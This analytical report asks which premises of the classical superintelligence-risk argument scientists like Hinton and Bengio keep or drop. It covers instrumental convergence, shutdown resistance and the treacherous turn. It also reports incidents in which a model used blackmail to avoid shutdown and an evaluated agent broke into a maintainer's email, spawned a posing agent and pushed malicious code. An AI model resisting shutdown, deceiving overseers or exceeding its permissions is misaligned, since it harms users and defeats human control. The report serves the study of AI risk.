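# Which premises of the classical superintelligence argument machine learning scientists keep and which they drop

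## The classical argument and the scientists compared with it

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. For about sixty years, a small number of writers have argued that building one could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, started this line of thought in 1965 when he proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion". Around 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added claims about the goals such machines would have. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, assembled the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The classical argument is the case these four developed,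 most of it before 2015.

Since then, some of the best-known scientists in machine learning, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have also begun to warn of catastrophe. They keep some premises of the classical argument and do without others. Listing the premises separately makes it possible to see which.

### Six premises and a conclusion

The classical authors left no single numbered list. John Danaher, who worked through Bostrom's book on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), had to rebuild the argument for doom from clues in the text. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, remark that hardly anyone spells out its structure. Pieced together from all four authors, it goes like this:

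1. Once AI systems are good enough at designing AI systems, improvement feeds on itself, and AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it very quickly (an intelligence explosion with a fast takeoff).
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources (instrumental convergence).
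4. A capable agent must act as if it were maximizing expected utility, because otherwise others can exploit it (the coherence argument).
5. The first superintelligence will have a lead large enough to take complete control of the world (a decisive strategic advantage).
6. If values slightly different from ours shape the future, that future will be worth almost nothing (value fragility).

Therefore, unless its makers have managed to give it the right goals beforehand, the first superintelligence will plausibly cause an existential catastrophe.

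Good contributed the loop in the first premise. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and people would fall far behind. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the passage as far as Good's line that this would be the last invention people need ever make. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes the rest of the sentence, in which Good already shows a concern about control by adding the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how people can control it.

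Good gave a date for all this (more probably than not, within the twentieth century) but no speed. Yudkowsky frames the speed as a question about returns, and illustrates it with a nuclear pile. What matters in a pile is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. Below 1 the reaction dies out, slightly above 1 it grows steadily, and far above 1 it explodes. For AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement a given improvement buys. Bostrom's book has a schematic equation for the same thing:

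$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

*I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the "optimization power", or skilled effort, that goes into improving it, and *R* is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. At first people supply most of *O*. Past a crossover point the system itself supplies most of it, so every gain in *I* also raises *O*. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, steady human effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, with *R* falling in inverse proportion to *I*. Once the system contributes as much as everyone else combined, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity reaches a thousand times its crossover level in just under 18 months. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes many years or decades, so even this runaway growth falls in between. Speed matters to the argument because it takes away the time people would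 have to notice trouble and respond.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its name and standard statement. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, whatever the ends are. Yudkowsky supports the thesis by describing how an agent with an arbitrary goal could be built. If a system can answer the purely factual question of which actions would lead to the most paperclips, connecting its answers to motors produces an agent that pursues paperclips, as competently as its answers allow. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. It counters the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become wise or kind on its own.

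The idea behind instrumental convergence comes from Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk the following month, which he posted as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, his example was a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so a capable enough one will resist being switched off. It will also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because more computers let it play more and better chess. Bostrom later listed five instrumental goals of this kind: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. With this premise, the argument no longer depends on the machine being malicious. People are made of useful matter,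 depend on much more of it, and can get in the way, so a machine with no feelings about them could have a reason to remove them.

Omohundro is also the source here for coherence, which he takes from economics. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that is not open to exploitation behaves as if it had some utility function *U* over outcomes and some probabilities *P*, and always chose the action *a* with the highest value of

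$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes. His example of an agent that fails the test prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, it will drive to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and has burned time and energy to stand where it stood before. Rivals can turn such loops into money. Competition only punishes the weaknesses that someone currently exploits, Omohundro argues, whereas a machine examining its own design would look for all of them and remove what it could afford to. In the classical argument this is what turns a messy program, whose builders perhaps never wrote down a goal, into an agent with one definite objective and a motive to guard it.

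Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a technological and other lead sufficient for complete world domination. An agent that had one and used it could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The premise supplies the scale of the disaster. Without it, a machine with bad goals is one dangerous actor among several, and others may contain it. (Vold and Harris use the same phrase more loosely, for ability well above the human level in some relevant domain, so the words do not always carry Bostrom's meaning in later literature.)

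Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares this to a telephone number, since dialling nine of ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90% the right person. It also imagines aliens who share nearly all human values but have a much lower setting for boredom. They might spend most of their computing power replaying one peak experience forever, with slightly different pixel colors. MIRI distinguishes fragility from complexity of value, the thesis that even an idealized version of what people want takes a very long description. Complexity makes human values hard to write down. If value is also fragile, getting them nearly right is not enough, so roughly good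 intentions cannot be expected to lead to a roughly good future.

The classical argument's conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, gives the central thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that people could in principle, though with great difficulty, design a self-improving AI with stable and humane goals. He concluded from the premises only that the outcome would be far better if people solved that problem in time than if they did not.

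### Which premises lean on which

Dropping one premise removes part of the support for some of the others. Decisive strategic advantage depends most heavily on a fast takeoff. Bostrom compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far the leader is ahead of the next project. For six technologies over which the superpowers raced in the twentieth century, he puts the gap between the leader and the nearest laggard at roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If a takeoff lasts two weeks, even the one-month lead is enough, because the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. If it lasts twenty years, a five-year lead might not be enough, and several projects would be in takeoff at once. In a takeoff of intermediate length, the leader might or might not gain a decisive advantage.

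Tom Adamczewski, who analyzed the book while at Bostrom's institute, finds that two further claims also depend on the sudden jump: that people cannot solve the problem by trial and error, and that there will probably be a treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, uses that term for an AI cooperating while it is weak and striking once it is strong. The turn depends on the jump because, if ability grew gradually, clumsier systems would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught. It also depends on instrumental convergence, because looking harmless in testing would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

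The argument for an intelligence explosion in turn relies partly on instrumental convergence to explain why an AI that could improve itself would do so. Vold and Harris, following Omohundro and Bostrom, answer that greater intelligence helps with nearly any goal. This premise is unnecessary, however, if people build the system to improve AI, because the system then needs no drive of its own to improve itself.

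The most alarming form of instrumental convergence, unlimited acquisition of resources, in turn assumes a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom attributes it to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals. Among competitors of similar power, he says, acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile, and the strategic reasons become too complicated to infer easily.

Coherence is a less settled part of the argument. In Omohundro's version, it follows from self-improvement and explains why a system would protect its utility function. Bostrom derives self-preservation without requiring perfectly consistent preferences. An agent needs only a final goal that extends some way into the future, since it can help bring that goal about if it is still around. Both versions assume that the system has goals at all, an assumption that Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*,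 single out for further scrutiny.

Orthogonality doesn't depend on any other premise in the list, but it is only a claim about what is possible, so it predicts very little alone. It predicts more when combined with fragility. If almost any goal is possible and only a tiny region of goals is acceptable, a builder with poor control over an AI's goals will probably give it unacceptable ones. Fragility matters most when one agent decides everything. If power stays divided, an AI with slightly wrong values spoils only its own share of the future.

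### The concerned scientists

This report compares the classical argument with the views of "concerned scientists", meaning researchers known for work in mainstream machine learning who publicly warn of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Hinton and Bengio are the clearest cases. Both helped develop the neural network methods behind present AI systems, shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work, and were well known long before they began to warn about AI. The definition sets no condition on the reasons for a scientist's warning, because choosing people by which premises they accept would decide the result of the comparison in advance.

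Some people therefore belong to both groups. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Vold and Harris list his 2019 book with Bostrom's as one of two book-length defences of the worry about control. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI systems from human feedback, and in 2014 he debated Bostrom's chapters in an online reading group run by Katja Grace. David Krueger is a machine learning professor who has long taken part in discussions of existential risk. He co-authored early experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, restated the older case and later recast it in terms of deep learning. Dan Hendrycks built some of the field's standard benchmarks and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

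All five count as concerned scientists, but they knew the classical literature well, and some helped write the work that continued it. When one of them affirms a classical premise, that is therefore poor evidence that people reach it independently through machine learning. The same statement from Hinton or Bengio is stronger evidence.

Many eminent machine learning researchers do not expect a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the most prominent. These sceptics are outside the group, but their objections to particular premises appear later.

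### Four things "dropping" a premise can mean

Saying that scientists have dropped a premise, such as the intelligence explosion or value fragility, can mean that they deny it, weaken it, replace it with another, or just don't mention it.

In 2015, years before his own warnings, Bengio came close to denying one premise, that AI could keep improving itself. In remarks that Vold and Harris quote, he speculated that every form of intelligence may run into a "wall-of-complexity" because difficulties grow exponentially. If so, self-improvement would stall.

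A scientist can weaken a premise without dropping it, as Christiano did in a reading group comment under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014). He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. This turns Bostrom's forecast into a conditional claim, and Christiano thought the condition fairly unlikely to be met.

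Replacing a premise means putting something else in its place so that the argument still reaches a bad outcome. Adamczewski recounts that Christiano and Grace later replaced the sudden jump. In their version, AI systems with the wrong goals spread gradually through the economy until human values fade from prominence.

Silence about a premise is the hardest of the four to interpret. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper summarizes the discussion of AI goals in four theses and omits value fragility for brevity, which doesn't mean he had given it up. MIRI, his own institute, listed fragility as a separate thesis that same year, and in the 2009 essay he had called it the single statement that drew on more of his earlier writing than any other. Scientists who sign a one-sentence statement or give a ten-minute interview are briefer still, so their silence about a premise is weak evidence that they disbelieve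 it. Silence is stronger evidence when someone writes out a long argument, reaches the step where the premise would help, and supports that step in some other way.

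## What joint statements and consensus reports assert

Since 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and many of their colleagues have signed joint texts, ranging from one sentence to 220 pages, warning that AI could end in catastrophe. None of the statements uses the coherence argument, a decisive strategic advantage or value fragility, which are three premises of the classical argument. No text states the orthogonality thesis explicitly either, though some assume something like it. Instrumental convergence appears in a looser form. The intelligence explosion is a minor theme until July 2026, when employees of the AI companies make a version of it central to their own statement.

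### Warnings without a route

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, asserts the least of these texts. Its one sentence ranks mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention superintelligence, goals or control. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told reporters that there were "numerous pathways" to such risks. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) lists bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among them. So someone who worried only about terrorists using AI to design a plague could sign the statement and still reject all six classical premises.

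Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and its letter has 31,810 signatures. The letter comes closest to the classical argument when it asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to an answer to these questions, which come after others about propaganda and lost jobs. The signatories do assert that labs are racing to build systems that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control.

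The letter supports its claim that AI poses "profound risks" with a footnote citing twelve works, including classical ones such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's 2019 book. The footnote also cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which is about the dangers of ever larger language models and does not discuss superintelligence.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of mainly Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. Its statement, excerpted in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, called for joint action against "uncontrolled frontier AI development". The second meeting, in Beijing, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement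 on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which includes several ideas from the classical argument as things to forbid. Under the statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or "unduly increase its power and influence". Nor should any system be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

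A ban on self-improvement presupposes that self-improvement is possible and dangerous, but not that it would be fast or that a system would start it unprompted. Similarly, people can agree to forbid power-seeking without accepting instrumental convergence. The same is true of the *Singapore Consensus*, a safety research agenda that first appeared in 2025. The principles in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include interruptibility and human oversight, and someone can want a working off switch without accepting Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being turned off.

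The Venice statement of September 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), warns that "loss of human control or malicious use" could be catastrophic for all of humanity but gives no mechanism for either. It also gives the Beijing red lines less prominence, mentioning them only as examples of lines that developers should show they will not cross.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 says that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. Omohundro had derived such behaviour by reasoning about goal-seeking machines, while the statement points to examples that other researchers can check. The emphasis moved to misuse at the next meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration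 predicts that people with minimal technical skill will have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and it places loss of control among later challenges.

Other statements report premises as someone else's opinion. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It mentions extinction only in a context note, as the last in a list of concerns that others have raised. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, also from 2025, cites "many experts" for the warning that control will become harder.

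The International AI Safety Reports, chaired by Bengio, summarize evidence for governments, so they present premises of the superintelligence argument without endorsing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) had an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The 2025 edition reports that expert views of loss of control range from implausible to likely. The 2026 edition treats a dramatic acceleration, if AI begins to speed up AI research, as one plausible course up to 2030, alongside a plateau and steady progress.

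The clearest exception is *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see a "real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. The statement therefore keeps a weaker version of the first classical premise, which includes Good's loop but makes no claim about its speed. Not all the signatories are scientists (they include a recruiter and a content producer), but one is Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed the extinction sentence and the Beijing red lines.

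| Text | AI speeding up AI research | Bad goals and power-seeking | Worst outcome in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Omitted | Omitted | Loss of control of civilization, as a question |
| Center for AI Safety, one sentence, May 2023 | Omitted | Omitted | Extinction |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Self-improvement as a red line | Power-seeking and deception as red lines | "Catastrophic or even existential risks" |
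| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Asserted in passing | Asserted, as something that could happen | Marginalization or extinction |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Omitted | Omitted | Catastrophe for all of humanity |
| International AI Safety Reports, 2025 and 2026 | Hedged, as one possible course | Hedged, with experts divided | Loss of control, as a disputed risk |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | No argument from it | A matter for research and safeguards | No argument for a particular outcome |
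| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | No part of the main case | Asserted, from observed behaviour | Escape from human control |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Omitted | Omitted | Extinction, as a concern others have raised |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Asserted, and central | Omitted | Systems beyond human control |

### The argument in Science

Only the *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), contains a full argument for catastrophe. Its 25 authors include Russell, Yao, Song and David Krueger, as well as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

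"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) begins with the race between companies to build generalist AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, a calculation the paper doesn't make, these figures give roughly tenfold growth a year in effective training resources (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). In principle, money and human engineers could supply all of that growth without help from AI. The paper then says there is no fundamental reason for progress to slow or stop at the human level. AI had already passed people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. It can also act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and communicate at higher bandwidth, and its owners can run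 millions of copies.

They conclude that people must take seriously the possibility that generalist systems will outperform humans across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next". That level of ability is lower than superintelligence, and the conclusion does not cover how long systems would take to go from human level to far beyond it.

The paper then explains how AI systems could acquire harmful goals. Companies are trying to build AI that pursues goals on its own, and developers had quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and use other software. Malicious people could deliberately give such systems harmful goals. Well-meaning developers could do so by accident, because the reward signal in training usually fails to capture everything they intend, and the system pursues the objective as literally specified. Training data also never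 covers every situation, so a system may pursue undesirable goals in unfamiliar ones.

A system with such goals could pursue them by undesirable means. It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, form coalitions with people and other AI systems, copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention, or plant security holes in banking and military software. This is a weaker version of instrumental convergence, because Omohundro expected such behaviour by default, whereas the *Science* paper claims only that systems could act this way. The paper adds that an AI system might learn these strategies from humans, which Omohundro's chess robot did not.

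The authors also argue that AI could gain influence without scheming, because AI systems "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, a company, government or army that keeps paying people to check its decisions may lose out to rivals that have stopped. Each therefore has a reason to hand a little more control to AI, and AI systems end up in critical roles.

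Either route may cause people to irreversibly lose the ability to intervene. The authors write that this could end in large-scale loss of life and of the biosphere, and in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

The argument in the *Science* paper needs little from the classical premises. The coherence argument would explain why a messy program ends up pursuing a goal, but in this paper companies deliberately build AI to pursue goals because they expect to profit from it. A decisive strategic advantage would explain how one system overpowers everyone else, but the paper describes a handover to many systems across whole economies. Value fragility would make slightly wrong goals ruinous, but the paper's argument needs only plainly undesirable goals and people who can no longer correct them. As a result, the last step, from lost control to extinction, has less support. Orthogonality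 remains in a practical form, as the expectation that the problems of making AI safe are unlikely to solve themselves as systems become more capable.

The paper addresses the intelligence explosion in one sentence, which says that AI progress speeds up further progress because developers use AI to help with programming, data collection and chip design. The half on governance also lists AI's potential to "progress explosively" among the features that make it unlike other technologies. Every step above would still follow without either remark. The main policy proposal doesn't depend on speed either. It calls for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and loosen if progress slows, so governments could adopt them without agreeing on a timeline.

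The authors supported these steps in other ways, so they evidently thought they could make the case for catastrophe without the missing premises. Some of the 25 may still believe those premises.

### How joint drafting removes premises

Suppose one drafter expects catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, a second from a gradual handover to machines, and a third from an engineered plague. All three can sign a sentence saying that AI could be catastrophic, but if it also gives one of their reasons, the other two may not sign. Leaving the reasons out avoids this problem, but the sentence then doesn't explain how AI could cause a catastrophe.

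A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. If each of 25 co-authors has a 90% chance of accepting some disputed premise, independently of the rest, the chance that all 25 accept it is

$$0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7%. Real co-authors are not independent, and many will let a sentence pass that they half believe, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a premise that nearly everyone in the group accepts can easily fail to reach the page. The conclusion is much safer, because a co-author needs only one route to it. Bengio and colleagues come close to admitting the problem in their abstract, where they write that there is no consensus on how exactly extreme risks arise.

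The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* hold quite different views of the danger, and the statement contains only what all of them could accept. They could attach personal comments, and a plain-text copy on GitHub preserves the 70 that were public on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a race towards an intelligence explosion and compares it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky did in 2013. Gao's colleague Alex Zhao considers an arms race with China a much larger threat. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic names safety, labor markets, democratic institutions and the environment. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.

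The superintelligence statement drew a still wider range of supporters. When it came out in October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon among them. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes some of their reasons. Bengio wants AI systems that are incapable of harming people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. Russell uses no classical premise to defend the proposal, citing instead the developers' own view that there is a significant chance of human extinction. The signatories may also have had different machines in mind, since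 the statement's website describes superintelligence as far better than all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release describes it as better at "most".

### What a signature reveals about its signer

The claims in a joint text are better evidence of its signatories' views than its omissions are. Everyone who signs has at least tolerated every claim, but an omission may be due to a single objector, a hurried drafter or a word limit. Scientists who write a paper together have presumably also examined its claims more closely than most of the 31,810 people who signed the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, which organized that letter, warns in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the answers there do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

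Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, co-authored the *Science* paper in May and signed the Venice statement in September. Self-improvement is a red line in the Beijing text, a passing remark in the paper and absent from the Venice statement. The four scientists are unlikely to have changed their minds together twice in six months. The differences more likely reflect the purpose of each text. The Beijing text was meant to set prohibitions, the paper to present an argument and the Venice statement to call for institutions.

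So the gaps in the table don't show whether Hinton or Bengio has dropped a classical premise. Only what they write and say individually can show that, and even then the wording matters. For example, Song raises recursive self-improvement in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, though the *Science* paper she co-wrote barely discusses it. But she says only that "many researchers" consider it plausible within the next few years, not how likely she thinks it is.

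## Independent goals and power-seeking, the premises scientists keep

Hinton, Bengio and Russell all keep two of the six classical premises, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, though they often argue for them without naming them. Each thesis has a weak form that few people dispute and a strong form that many do, so it matters which form a warning relies on.

### Weak and strong forms

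The weak form of the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom stated it, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. The strong form is that the AI systems people actually train will often end up with goals those people would object to. The weak form doesn't establish the strong one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose objection Bales and colleagues discuss, points out that developers' intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain the goals of future systems.

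Convergence takes more steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal realization: certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

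Bostrom claimed that certain resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (goal realization), and inferred that agents are likely to pursue those resources (goal pursuit). Thorstad thinks the inference is shaky, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. It is even harder to show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree (catastrophic goal pursuit), since most people want some money but hardly anyone wants total power over humanity.

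### Hinton, Russell and Bengio on goals and control

In Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said the central difficulty is that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). This is weak orthogonality, which isn't alarming by itself because it allows for a harmless superintelligence as much as a murderous one. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds the same view and finds it reassuring. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters.

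Hinton therefore needs the strong form, and argues for it from the way companies build AI. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Hinton said in Toronto that getting answers people like is not the same as getting a system that pursues the intended goals. In his 2024 Nobel Prize speech, quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, he said that companies motivated by short-term profits will not make safety their top priority, and he called for research on how to prevent digital beings "from wanting to take control".

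Hinton has argued in interviews since 2023 that AI systems might seek control because they have to set themselves subgoals to be useful at complicated tasks. He says a system will soon work out that gaining more control is a good subgoal, because control helps with nearly everything else. This is the instrumental convergence argument, and it includes the disputed step of inferring what an agent will do from what would help it.

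Russell's counterpart to Omohundro's chess robot is one that someone sends to fetch coffee. It has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it too has a reason to resist shutdown. A little algebra (not Russell's) shows what the example depends on. Let *V* be the value, by the robot's own measure, of the work it has left to do, and *p* the probability that someone will switch it off first. Let *c* be the cost of disabling the switch, and *w* the weight that the robot's objective gives to not interfering with people. If disabling the switch removes the risk entirely, the robot gains by doing so whenever

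$$pV > c + w$$

No term represents a wish to survive. If *w* is zero and the switch is easy to disable, even a small risk of shutdown gives the system an incentive to disable it. A large *w* or a small *V* removes that incentive. Much of the argument about convergence is over how large *w* and *V* will be in real systems.

Bengio makes the most explicit case, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). He and his colleagues cite Omohundro and say the main reason to expect AI systems to preserve themselves is that survival helps with almost any other goal. A system with a strong goal of preserving itself would look for a way to avoid shutdown. To be more certain of surviving, it might end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never disable it. In the extreme case, it could guarantee this by eliminating everyone. Bengio and his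 colleagues also keep Bostrom's treacherous turn, and expect that any deal such a system made with people would probably last only until it could take over.

They also describe ways an AI could come to preserve itself without instrumental convergence. Some people would be happy to see AI replace humanity and might build self-preserving systems on purpose, and others might do so because they want something more human to talk to. A language model could also pick up the goal by imitating human writing, since people generally want to go on living. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes Hinton combining imitation with convergence. He said that a language model that resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off had learned to do so by absorbing internet text and "figured that was a good policy".

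All this assumes that AI systems have fairly stable goals, which is a separate question. The argument Bengio and colleagues make requires a serious prospect that present training methods will produce bad goals, and they support this premise by pointing to flaws in the training. It also requires that some systems would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe, but only some, because one might be enough. They call the likelihood unknown and appeal to the precautionary principle that people should evaluate a risk before taking it when the harm could be extreme. Someone who considers takeover probable, as Christiano does, needs a stronger premise about how often trained systems will pursue goals to catastrophic ends.

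### Whether power-seeking has to evolve

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reject the step from intelligence to power-seeking. In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that AI never needed to evolve, so it lacks the survival instinct that would drive it to dominate others.

In an online exchange that year, Russell answered LeCun with the example of the coffee robot, which resists shutdown without any instinct. LeCun replied that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. In the inequality, *V* would be small and *w* would be large. LeCun was no longer denying that the incentive could exist, but arguing that competent engineers would remove it.

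Bengio and colleagues grant that a perfectly specified safety goal would minimise the danger from instrumental goals, but they doubt that anyone could write one. A foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, and a system pursuing its main goal would have a reason to find any that the list left out.

Thorstad answers that nobody may need to write such a list, because language models already understand a good deal of morality. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer quickly and induces tumours in every living person to run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. The refusal is decent evidence that a capable system wouldn't misunderstand the request, but weaker evidence about how it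 would act, since Hinton worries that a system can give the right answers without having the right goals.

In Toronto, Christiano described an incident from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. The first agent was pursuing an assigned task rather than its own survival, but it treated a person as an obstacle, as the coffee robot would.

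Another weakness of the evolution objection is that even if AI doesn't evolve, it could acquire evolved drives by imitating the writing of people, who did. Competition may also act as a kind of selection, because companies and countries favour more autonomous systems. This part of the debate is ongoing, and in *What Does AI Want?* Boudry disputes a warning about "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and answers the title's question with "nothing much".

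### Whether a superintelligence would keep a bad goal

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the classical argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon accept that orthogonality may be true of instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to ends. But they think an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer, general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal. The objection is also in tension with convergence, because Bostrom expected agents to protect their final goals from change.

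Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity. The claim that only reflective systems are dangerous also looks doubtful. To be dangerous, an AI needs to be very good at the tasks that bring power, such as persuasion, hacking and making money, and none of them obviously requires it to examine its own values.

### Whether most goals favour power

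The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has tested convergence by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his result as showing that such an agent would be biased towards particular choices but not guaranteed to make them. One bias is towards keeping options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow argues disempowering humanity might close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent biased towards keeping options open also need not be biased towards making them as secure as possible.

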